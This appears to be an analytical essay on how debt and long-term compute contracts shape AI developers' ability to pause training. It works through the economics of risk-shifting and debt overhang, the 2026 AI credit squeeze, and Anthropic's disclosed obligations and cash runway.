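The published terms of these contracts require a developer to keep paying but allow it to stop training. A pause could still lead to default if it left the developer short of money or made lenders less willing to finance the developer and its suppliers.

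A pause could most directly lead a developer to breach its contracts by reducing its revenue, since customers may leave for rivals with newer models. In the earlier example, a developer that paused had $30 billion to pay $35 billion of bills. Under its agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI would have to give notice once it expected to be unable to pay its fees at any point in the next four months. If it then missed payments, CoreWeave could suspend the service and eventually end the contract.

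If CoreWeave had borrowed against that contract on the May terms, ending the contract would put CoreWeave's own subsidiary in default. CoreWeave would therefore have a strong reason to accept late payment, as long as it could pay its lenders in the meantime.

A credit downgrade would cause harm more slowly. It isn't an event of default under the May loan, but lenders would charge more for the next one. CoreWeave pays 3.25 percentage points more above the benchmark on its August loan than on its March loan, or about $85 million a year on $2.6 billion. The two loans differ in several ways, so this is only a rough guide to how much more a company pays to borrow when its customer is less creditworthy. Several such increases could matter more than any single covenant to a company that has to borrow every few months to finish what it has started.

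Refinancing is riskier where the debt lasts longer than the income behind it. When the contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan end, after about three years on average, CoreWeave will have to rent out the chips again at the market price. If every developer had paused training by then and rents had halved, a subsidiary that once earned $150 million would earn $75 million at most. It couldn't pay its lenders $100 million, even though no customer had broken a contract.

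A missed construction date could cause trouble before a data center earns anything. In *Financing the Data Center Boom*, Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026) warn that delays can give tenants the right to cancel a lease, and a backstop tied to that lease may then never take effect. A developer's pause wouldn't slow builders directly, but it could lead lenders to hold back money or suppliers to ask for payment in advance. Governments can also cause delays. In July 2026, New York State stopped issuing environmental permits for the largest data centers for up to a year.

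So far, customers have had good reasons to accept delays. Fortune (2025) reported that when a data center for CoreWeave fell behind schedule in 2025, the customer agreed to push back both the delivery date and the end date, so the contract kept its full value. That customer presumably still wanted the chips. A developer that had paused training might use a delay as a chance to cancel, which would free it from some of its bills and leave the builder and its lenders with the loss.

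### Three kinds of halt

If a developer also stopped selling its existing models, its income would collapse while most of its bills stayed the same. The table compares that case with a training pause and a government-ordered halt. Where the published terms don't settle the result, the table gives the likely one or lists it as unclear.

| Contract | Training pause | Halt to sales | Halt ordered by government |
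|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds | Interest is still due | Interest is still due, and the company defaults if its cash runs out | Interest is probably still due |
| Meta's Hyperion lease | Rent is still due until the next renewal, when Meta can leave and cover any shortfall in value | The same, with rent paid from Meta's other income | Unclear whether the lease excuses rent |
| CoreWeave's May loan | No default if customers keep paying | Default if a customer's contract ends early or income falls too low and CoreWeave doesn't make up the difference | 90 days to replace a customer contract that the order suspends |
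| OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave | Fees are still due | Fees are still due, and OpenAI must give notice if it expects to be unable to pay | Fees are probably due if only OpenAI must stop. They normally end if CoreWeave must stop the service, and OpenAI can cancel after 30 days |
| Anthropic's chip lease, with Broadcom's backstop | Rent is still due | If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom takes over the lease or covers most of the senior lenders' loss | Unclear whether the lease excuses rent |
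| Fluidstack's data center leases, with Google's backstop | Rent is still due once the buildings open | If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' loss | If the order stops construction, the leases and Google's support may never begin |

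## How debt changes a company's willingness to stop

Debt can influence whether a developer keeps training long before it misses a payment, even if no contract requires it to continue. Shareholders control the company while lenders bear part of the loss if it fails, so what is best for one group may be bad for the other. Economists have found that this conflict can make a borrower either reluctant to stop or too quick to give up.

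### Why a borrower may gamble

In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a problem now called risk-shifting. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they have invested, and lenders bear any loss beyond that. When a company is close to failing, its shareholders have little left to lose from a risky project and may have a lot to gain.

Suppose an AI company owes $100 billion. If it pauses training, its assets will be worth $110 billion. If it continues, they will be worth either $160 billion or $30 billion, with equal probability, for an average of $95 billion. Pausing is therefore worth $15 billion more to shareholders and lenders combined. But shareholders would keep only $10 billion after a pause, whereas if the company continues, they get either $60 billion or nothing, for an average of $30 billion. Lenders would get the full $100 billion after a pause,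 but an average of only $65 billion if the company continues.

The shareholders' choice depends on how much the company owes:

| Debt | Shareholders expect from pausing | Shareholders expect from continuing | Lenders expect from pausing | Lenders expect from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $110 billion | $95 billion | – | – |
| $50 billion | $60 billion | $55 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
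| $60 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | $45 billion |
| $80 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion | $55 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion | $65 billion |

At $100 billion of debt, continuing costs lenders $35 billion and gains shareholders $20 billion, so both could benefit from a deal to pause. If lenders offered to cut the debt to $75 billion in exchange for a pause, shareholders would get $35 billion instead of $30 billion, and lenders would get $75 billion instead of $65 billion. The cut has to be conditional on the pause. If lenders forgave debt unconditionally, they would have to reduce it below $60 billion before shareholders preferred to pause, and lenders would rather keep the full debt and let the company continue. The deal therefore works only if lenders can check whether the company is training.

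Limited liability also protects shareholders from the cost of harm the company does to others. Suppose the bad outcome includes an accident that leaves the company owing $200 billion in damages. The indebted company's shareholders get nothing with or without the accident, so it doesn't affect their decision. If the company had no debt, the accident would cost its shareholders the remaining $30 billion, which is far less than the damage but gives them one more reason to pause.

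This argument assumes that training is riskier than pausing. If rivals keep training, a pause could be the riskier choice, because customers might stay or might all leave at once. Shareholders of an indebted company would then favor the pause more than its average outcome justifies.

Debt affects the decision to keep training only if the company that owes the money also makes that decision. CoreWeave's shareholders may want to gamble on more data centers, but CoreWeave doesn't decide whether OpenAI trains another model. However, AI developers also owe large fixed payments, and limited liability works the same way whether the unpaid creditor is a bank or a cloud company.

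### Borrowing to compete harder

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, showed that a firm could benefit from this taste for risk. In their model, two firms choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they learn how strong demand will be. Extra output is usually most profitable when demand is strong. If a firm has so much debt that its shareholders get nothing when demand is weak, they choose its output as though demand were sure to be strong. Brander and Lewis compare the firm to a football team that is behind late in the game and takes risks it would normally avoid.

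In the earlier worked example, the price was 100 minus total output, each unit cost $40, and two firms each made 20 units and earned $400. Suppose now that the 100 will be either 109 or 91, with equal chance. Firms without debt still make 20 units each and expect to earn $400. If one firm owes lenders $300, it can't pay them in full when demand is weak, whatever it produces. It therefore makes 26 units, and its rival cuts back to 17.

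The indebted firm now expects to earn $442 before paying its lenders, and the rival expects $289. Lenders who foresee this would pay $254 for a promise of $300, so the original owners receive the whole benefit. But if both firms borrow, each makes 23 units and expects $322, less than if neither had borrowed.

Lenders would choose a lower output if they ran the firm, because they receive whatever it earns when demand is weak. A company may therefore become more cautious if its creditors take it over.

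The result reverses if extra effort adds most to profit in bad times. Brander and Lewis suggest that advertising may be like this, since it adds little when everyone is already buying. Capacity for serving AI customers fits the usual case, because it earns most when demand is strong. Training a new model is harder to classify, because it could add most to profit either in a booming market or when a developer is losing customers and needs something better to sell.

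Debt is also easier to undo than a data center, because lenders may agree to new terms. Schelling saw this weakness in contracts. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, a reply to Brander and Lewis, finds that the possibility of renegotiation may destroy the commitment if everyone has the same information, but that the commitment can survive if they don't.

Debt's effect on output also depends on the costs of bankruptcy, such as legal fees and lost customers. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly*, found that a fixed cost leads indebted firms to produce more. If the cost is proportional, output first falls as debt rises and then increases, so a moderately indebted firm may be the most careful. Later models also differ on the direction of debt's effect. Povel and Raith (2004) cite three in which debt makes firms more aggressive, two in which it makes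 them less so, and one in which it can do either.

### Why a borrower may hold back

Some companies with too much debt refuse projects that are worth doing, a problem now called debt overhang. Myers (1976) explained why in *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, the working paper behind a well-known 1977 article.

Suppose a company has assets of $70 billion and owes $100 billion. A project would cost $20 billion and add $25 billion to the value of its assets. If shareholders provide the $20 billion, the assets rise to $95 billion, all of which is owed to the lenders. The shareholders would have spent $20 billion and received nothing, so they refuse. They would gain only if the project added more than $50 billion, which is its $20 billion cost plus the $30 billion gap between the company's assets and its debts.

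Both examples involve a company in trouble, but the gamble requires no new money from shareholders. An AI company that already has its chips can gamble with them mostly at its lenders' expense, but it needs new money to build the next data center. Debt could therefore lead the same company to keep training on the chips it has and to stop building. It could also lead shareholders to refuse to fund safety work. If the $20 billion paid for precautions that prevented $25 billion of losses, lenders would again receive the whole benefit.

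Myers doubted that a loan contract could solve this. Shareholders can't be forced to add money to a company with limited liability, and a court can rarely tell whether managers turned down a good project or a bad one. But existing lenders can agree to let a new lender fund the project and be repaid first. If the new lender provides the $20 billion, the old lenders are left with about $75 billion instead of $70 billion. CoreWeave's loans through subsidiaries work in a similar way, so it can keep growing despite heavy debts as long as customers keep signing contracts.

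In Myers's model, a company can also borrow only up to a limit, whatever interest rate it offers. If it promises lenders more, its shareholders turn down more projects, which leaves less money to repay the lenders. The limit is lower for companies whose value depends mainly on future investments than for those whose value comes mainly from assets they already own. An AI developer's next model is a future investment, which may be one reason so much AI debt is backed by chips, buildings and signed contracts instead.

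Jensen returned to the subject in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), which examines companies with free cash flow, the cash left over once a company has paid for every project that is worth more than it costs. Managers often prefer to spend this cash on growth instead of returning it to shareholders. Debt stops them because they have to pay the cash out as interest. Jensen's main example was the oil industry around 1980, when companies with plenty of cash kept exploring for oil although the returns were poor. Takeovers financed with debt later forced some of them to cut back.

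If Jensen is right, the AI companies most likely to build too much are those with the most cash and the least debt. Alphabet's and Meta's negative free cash flow doesn't rule this out, because the accounting figure is calculated after subtracting all data center spending, whether or not it is worth the money.

Rivals can also exploit a company's dependence on lenders. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein (1990) considered investors who can't observe a firm's true profit and therefore threaten to stop funding it unless it pays enough back. That threat discourages the firm from understating its profit, but it also gives a richer competitor a reason to drive the firm's profit down so that it loses its funding.

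For example, suppose a specialist cloud company can refinance its debt next year only if it meets a profit target, and must close if it can't refinance. A cash-rich rival would earn $10 billion next year if the specialist closed and $6 billion if it survived. By cutting prices now, the rival gives up $1 billion but raises the chance that the specialist misses its target from 20% to 70%. This increases the rival's expected profit next year by $2 billion, so the price cut is worthwhile. If lenders promised to refinance the specialist regardless of its profit, the rival would have no reason to cut prices, but the specialist would have less reason to repay its lenders. Bolton and Scharfstein found that the best contract leaves rivals some incentive to cut prices and borrowers some incentive not to repay.

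A pause would be especially risky for a developer that needs new funding soon, because a rival could release a better model, take its customers and leave it unable to borrow. The developer could avoid this risk by refusing to pause, or by borrowing less earlier.

### What indebted companies have done

In a 1995 study, Judith Chevalier tested these ideas on American supermarkets. In the 1980s many chains had gone through leveraged buyouts, in which the new owners borrow most of the purchase price and leave the company to repay it. Chevalier found that news of a buyout raised the share prices of competing chains in the same cities. Other chains were also more likely to enter a city or expand there if buyouts had left a large share of the city's supermarkets in debt. Investors and competitors apparently expected debt to make a supermarket less aggressive, whereas debt usually makes a company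 more aggressive in Brander and Lewis's model.

In a second study that year, Chevalier compared supermarket prices before and after buyouts. Prices rose in cities where the bought-out chain's rivals also had a lot of debt. They fell where a few rivals with little debt dominated the market, and these drops tended to occur where the indebted chain later left. Bolton and Scharfstein's theory predicts this pattern.

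Buyers don't choose buyout targets at random, so something else about those cities could explain the results. Chevalier and Scharfstein (1996) therefore studied the 1986 collapse in oil prices, which hurt the economies of oil-producing states. Local supermarket chains there raised their prices relative to national chains, which could draw on income from other parts of the country. Luigi Zingales (1998) took a similar approach, studying trucking companies after the US government deregulated their industry in 1980. Companies with heavy debt before deregulation were less likely to survive it, even when they were as efficient as the others, and they invested less in the meantime.

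Dan Kovenock and Gordon Phillips (1997) came closest to measuring willingness to stop, by following individual plants in ten American manufacturing industries. In concentrated industries, companies that had sharply increased their debt were more likely to close plants and less likely to invest.

Meghan Busse (2002) found that, between 1985 and 1992, major American airlines in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars.

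A company that needs cash quickly may raise prices or cut them, depending on its business. A supermarket can raise prices because its regular customers will pay more for a while before they switch stores. An airline can cut fares to fill empty seats next week at almost no extra cost. An AI developer short of cash could raise money fastest by using more of its chips to serve customers. A training run costs money now and brings in revenue later, so pressure to pay this quarter's bills should often favor pausing training, unless the developer will lose its customers within months without a better model.

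Evidence that distressed companies deliberately gamble is mixed. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) examined 31 heavily indebted companies that ran into financial trouble and found no sign that they had taken on riskier projects. Erik Gilje (2016) studied oil and gas producers, which can drill in proven fields or explore new ones, and found that they took fewer risks as they approached distress. Producers with bank loans, short-term debt or tight covenants reduced their risk the most. But Assaf Eisdorfer (2008) found that distressed companies invested more when markets were more uncertain, while healthy ones invested less.

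None of these industries is much like AI. Supermarkets and trucking companies weren't racing to build something that could transform the market, and an AI developer that expects an enormous payoff has more reason to gamble than an oil company drilling another well. Still, the studies suggest that lenders restrain borrowers more often than the simple risk-shifting example implies.

### The credit squeeze of 2026

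In the fall of 2026, lenders became much less willing to finance AI. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026). By then, debt was financing about a third of AI capital spending.

This was a rough test of how debt affects AI companies, because borrowing varies a lot from month to month and interest rates were rising for everyone. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.3% on October 14, as Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. Power shortages and local opposition were also delaying data centers.

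The change affected CoreWeave most. In June, the builder Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, for a data center that CoreWeave would use (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave also sold its own bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October, the yield on those bonds had risen to about 15%, EconoTimes reported. CoreWeave's payments on them didn't change, but each new $1 billion of bonds sold at 15% would require it to pay about $53 million more a year than at the June yield.

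Most of CoreWeave's existing debt costs far less than its ordinary bonds. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts 96% of the existing debt at about 7%, because lenders rely on the good credit of CoreWeave's customers. Buyers of the ordinary bonds don't have that protection, and if CoreWeave fails, they get only what remains after its subsidiaries' lenders are repaid. This wide gap in rates makes it expensive for CoreWeave to build anything that a customer hasn't already ordered.

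In October, bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss a payment, according to New York Times reporting cited in Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). A company in that position has the incentives of the gambler in the first example. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market misunderstood the company and that he was confident in its business model. A manager who believes this would keep building even if the company had no debt, so his confidence doesn't show that CoreWeave is gambling with its lenders' money.

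At first, higher costs didn't stop other builders either. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds with a 7.875% interest rate at 98.5 cents on the dollar, and had to promise to repay the principal in installments. In *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Dong (2026) notes that all four risky data center bonds sold since July had gone at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. Yet no builder had withdrawn a major deal by early October. One bond investor said many companies were racing to open as much capacity as possible and cared less about the cost.

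Lenders soon became stricter. The cloud company Nebius dropped plans for a high-yield bond in October and borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup against its own assets. By early November, some banks were reluctant to finance new projects even with support from Anthropic or Google, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). A builder willing to pay any interest rate still has to stop if nobody will lend to it, as Myers's model predicts.

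### Oracle and the delayed projects

Oracle had agreed to rent Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that is part of the Stargate plan with OpenAI. About 20 banks had lent the developers $18 billion, relying on that lease. In September 2026, after the state's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice reserving the right to delay its payments. Oracle said the project was still on schedule. Peck (2026) reported in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar.

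Oracle's debt pushed it to look for a way out of the project, but the project's banks have a reason to hold Oracle to it because they need the rent. Oracle's bondholders benefit if it can put off the rent, since that leaves more cash to pay them, and one investor told Peck that nobody should want Oracle to pay for a data center that doesn't exist. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never got power, according to Dong, but the banks' loans still fell in value.

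Developers delayed, withdrew or lost permission for at least 47 large US data center projects in 2026, according to a count by the research firm RegLayer that Parekh cites. Credit conditions explain only some of these setbacks. Microsoft pulled out of a British data center planned by the cloud company Nscale, at a site where the grid may not supply enough power until the 2030s. Money was a more direct problem for SB Energy, a SoftBank company that needs $174 billion to build the data centers it has promised, mostly to OpenAI. It had finished none of them when it put its stock market listing on hold. Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia, also shelved its listing.

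These setbacks reduce the computing power that developers will have in later years but don't take away the chips already running. A developer could train its next model on those chips while its suppliers struggled to finance new ones. There is little sign so far that expensive credit has led any developer to train less.

### Cash-rich companies and specialist borrowers

Tighter credit barely affected the largest companies. Reuters reported that the extra yield investors wanted on ten-year bonds from the biggest cloud companies rose by about half a percentage point over the year to early November, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies outside AI. On $10 billion of new bonds, that half point would add about $50 million a year in interest, while the rise in CoreWeave's yield since June would add more than $530 million. Goldman Sachs expected the big cloud companies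 to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026.

Alphabet or Meta could lose a great deal on AI and still repay its lenders, so its shareholders would bear almost the whole loss. Both are like the debt-free company in the first example, which does better to pause. They also have no debt overhang, and a price war won't cut off their funding. Debt gives these companies little reason to continue or to stop, so the decision depends on their managers' judgment. Jensen would worry about that judgment, since no lender can easily make them stop building.

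A specialist such as CoreWeave has much less freedom to set its own pace. Debt speeds up its building while customers are signing contracts, because it can borrow against each contract and its shareholders gain more from fast growth than its lenders do. Once lenders lose confidence, it can finish what it has started but may be unable to start anything else, so its building can stop abruptly even if its managers want to continue.

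OpenAI and Anthropic fall between the two. If a pause would leave their shareholders with little, fixed payments could tempt those shareholders to gamble on a better model, and a lender can't easily detect that choice. But both companies also need outside money for their next data centers, so investors worried about the risks of further training could refuse to fund it. The lenders who pulled back in the fall of 2026 were worried about being repaid, not about what the next models might do.

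## Whether a developer with large obligations could afford to pause

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish its accounts and describe its main contracts. This makes it the best company for testing whether a developer could pay its bills during a pause. It has promised to spend about 13 times its current annual revenue, but it holds a great deal of cash, and most of the bills come due years from now.

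### What Anthropic owes and what it earns

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations on November 10, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, and to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

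Some of this money may never come due. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the slightly smaller total from a week earlier came from deals that were cancellable or had conditions to meet before they began. Anthropic doesn't always control those conditions. For example, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points out that $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so losing these deals would hardly reduce its bills in the first year.

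Most of the other contracts are firm. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters reporting on a draft filing that covered $518 billion of spending. About 80% of that was spending Anthropic either couldn't cancel or owed regardless of how much compute it used. Anthropic wrote of its Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are the easiest to leave. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. The $70.7 billion may already reflect an early exit, so subtracting the saving could count it twice. The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under compute agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

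Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

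Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, or only about eight weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

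Against this, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. In November it raised $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from seven of its suppliers, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The total is $264.2 billion.

### How long the money would last

Suppose that Anthropic had stopped training more capable models on September 30, 2026, and that its revenue had stayed level from then on.

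- **Revenue** would be four times the third-quarter figure, or $67.8 billion a year.
- **Obligations** would be $70.7 billion in the first year. The other $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030 falls over the next 39 months, an average of $117.2 billion a year.
- **Other costs**, such as salaries, would be about $18.5 billion a year. This is an estimate from the third quarter, when Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges. Revenue of $17.0 billion less that profit and $9.9 billion of compute leaves $4.6 billion.

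In the first year, revenue would be $2.9 billion less than the obligations alone and $21.4 billion less than the obligations and other costs combined. From October 2027, those shortfalls would grow to $49.4 billion and $67.9 billion a year.

The table shows how long the money would last if revenue stayed level or dropped at the start of the pause. It assumes Anthropic pays every obligation, rents out none of its compute and raises no more money.

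| Revenue during the pause | Total shortfall by the end of 2030 | Money held on September 30 runs out | With November's share sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $67.8 billion a year | $242 billion | August 2029 | After 2030 |
| Drops by a quarter | $314 billion | January 2029 | May 2030 |
| Drops by half | $386 billion | August 2028 | October 2029 |

Anthropic could pay for a pause of a year or two even if it lost half its revenue. It couldn't pay for an indefinite one unless its revenue held up or its suppliers accepted less money. If revenue stayed level, Anthropic would have $22 billion left at the end of 2030. Without the share sales, it would have run out of money more than a year earlier.

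These dates are rough. The $146.6 billion includes a credit line that lenders might not let a struggling company use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in late October, and using that figure would make the dates about two or three months earlier. Payments from 2031 to 2045 average $30 billion a year, but they are probably larger in the early years because many of the contracts last ten years or less.

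The table also overstates what a pause would cost. Anthropic would face the same gap if it kept training and its revenue didn't grow, so the cost of a pause is the revenue growth it gives up, minus whatever it saves. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that revenue for the four quarters after September 2026 would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. If revenue stayed level, it would be $13.9 billion below the first figure and $125.8 billion below the second. Some of that growth would probably continue during a pause, since many businesses are still starting to use existing models.

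To cover its average bills from late 2027 to 2030, Anthropic needs about $136 billion of revenue a year, twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. If its quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would pass that level in the summer of 2027. Its revenue could then cover its existing contracts during a pause, provided its other costs hadn't grown much and it stopped signing new contracts. But its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week before November 2.

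Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for the chips that Anthropic leases. Using the full amount would give Anthropic about five more months in the worst case in the table. However, the notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so $42 billion of notes would grow to about $55 billion in three years. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period.

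Google, on the other hand, can make $30 billion of further funding depend on revenue targets. The published version of the agreement omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell how much growth Google expects. If a pause made Anthropic miss them, the company could lose the money when it most needed it. The sums above don't count the $30 billion, so losing it wouldn't widen the gap, but it would remove one way of closing it.

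### What a pause would leave idle

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, which would make research 80% of the total.

Those two figures don't fit Anthropic's reported total. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) cites a rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%, in compute expenses over the first nine months of the year, which implies a nine-month total of $18.8 billion. The third quarter accounted for $9.9 billion of that, leaving about $8.9 billion for the first half. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than compute. If serving customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion, research took at most 73%.

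At that share, research used about $7.2 billion of compute in the third quarter. A training pause would free only part of this, because safety research would continue and Anthropic's staff would still use Claude, the company's AI model, in their work.

Far more of the idle capacity would be compute that hasn't arrived yet. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. At that rate, it could serve $67.8 billion of annual revenue with about $10 billion of compute. Even if the cost per dollar doubled, Anthropic would need only $20 billion of the $117 billion a year it has promised to pay from late 2027. It bought the rest to serve future customers and train new models.

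Whether Anthropic could afford a long pause depends heavily on how much it could get for its spare compute. Suppose that from October 2027 it could rent out compute that costs it $80 billion a year for half that price. If its revenue stayed level, the total shortfall by the end of 2030 would drop from $242 billion to $112 billion, and it wouldn't have needed the share sales. If it lost half its revenue, its money, including the proceeds of the share sales, would last until just after the end of 2030.

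If only Anthropic pauses, it might be able to rent out its chips for more than half price, because its rivals would probably want them. The income would help pay for the pause, but the rivals could use the chips to train their own models, which would defeat much of the pause's purpose. Anthropic would also need its suppliers' permission to rent out much of this capacity, and a supplier such as Google might prefer to take the compute back and reduce Anthropic's bill.

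### Four ways of stopping

The cheapest way for a developer to stop on its own is to end training but keep releasing and selling the models it has already finished. If Anthropic did this, its products would keep improving for a while, and its revenue might not fall in the first few months.

Halting new releases would cost more, even if training continued. Anthropic's products would fall behind within months, while the company kept paying for research that brought in no revenue. It could still use the new models internally, for instance to write code. A halt to releases would therefore protect the public from any danger from wide use, but do little to slow the development of more capable AI.

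In a full halt, Anthropic would also stop selling its existing models. Without revenue, it would need $89.2 billion in the first year and about $136 billion in each later year. The $264.2 billion would still last until January 2029, or until March 2028 without the share sales. The company would be unlikely to recover its business after that, because every customer would have had to find another supplier.

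A coordinated slowdown would be much easier to afford, because customers would have less reason to leave if rivals slowed down too. Anthropic might also face less pressure to cut prices. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion in the first year and then grew by 25% a year, the shortfall would peak at about $105 billion in 2030. Anthropic could have covered that with the money it held before the share sales.

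| What stops | Revenue assumed | When the money runs out, including the share sales | Main risk to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Stays level | After 2030 | Customers leave once rivals release better models |
| New releases | Drops by half | October 2029 | The drop is a guess |
| Training, releases and all sales | None | January 2029 | Lenders and suppliers could act much earlier |
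| Part of training, at every developer | Level for a year, then grows 25% a year | After 2030 | Spare compute would be hard to rent out |

A slowdown across the industry could also lower other costs. Developers would bid less for scarce chips, so compute bought at short notice should get cheaper, and they might compete less for researchers. But rents for spare compute would fall, which matters most to a developer that has signed long contracts at high prices. Anthropic would probably still do better than if it paused alone, because keeping its revenue steady is worth more to it than getting a good price for idle chips. Losing half its revenue would cost it $34 billion a year, while renting out $80 billion of compute at a quarter of its cost instead of half would cost it $20 billion.

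### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for it. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the second is a target that OpenAI could lower without breaking a contract. Spread over 2026 to 2030, the $600 billion comes to $120 billion a year, close to Anthropic's average from late 2027.

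The companies differ more in how they can pay. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites reports from October that OpenAI was raising at least $30 billion to fund itself until a public offering in 2027. At $120 billion a year, $30 billion would pay for three months of compute. OpenAI also has income and other funds, but a developer about to sell shares has a strong reason not to announce a pause first. Anthropic was in that position until November 20.

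Alphabet and Meta owe similar amounts but earn far more. Alphabet's commitments of over $1 trillion are about two and a half times its 2025 revenue, and Meta's $800 billion is about four times its own. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, and neither would lose that revenue quickly if it stopped training larger models. They could afford a long pause if they cut their other spending, so their obligations would be a weak reason to refuse one.

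But Alphabet's income depends partly on other developers. Anthropic alone has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, so if Anthropic stopped growing and asked to renegotiate, Google would lose revenue that it may already have built data centers to earn. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Google owns 13.4% of the company, worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. If insisting on full payment bankrupted Anthropic, Google could lose more on its shares than it collected.

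Amazon, another big supplier, has a similar reason to be patient because it holds 14.6% of Anthropic and notes that convert into more shares. Broadcom has much less reason, since it bought only $1 billion of shares and Anthropic owes it about $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to resume training either. The company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The suppliers' shares have no votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its leaders could therefore choose to pause at a loss until the company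 ran out of money.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it removed the commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that promising to stop alone made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. He denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

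Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable but worrying. He took it as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the models. He also warned that without firm thresholds, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

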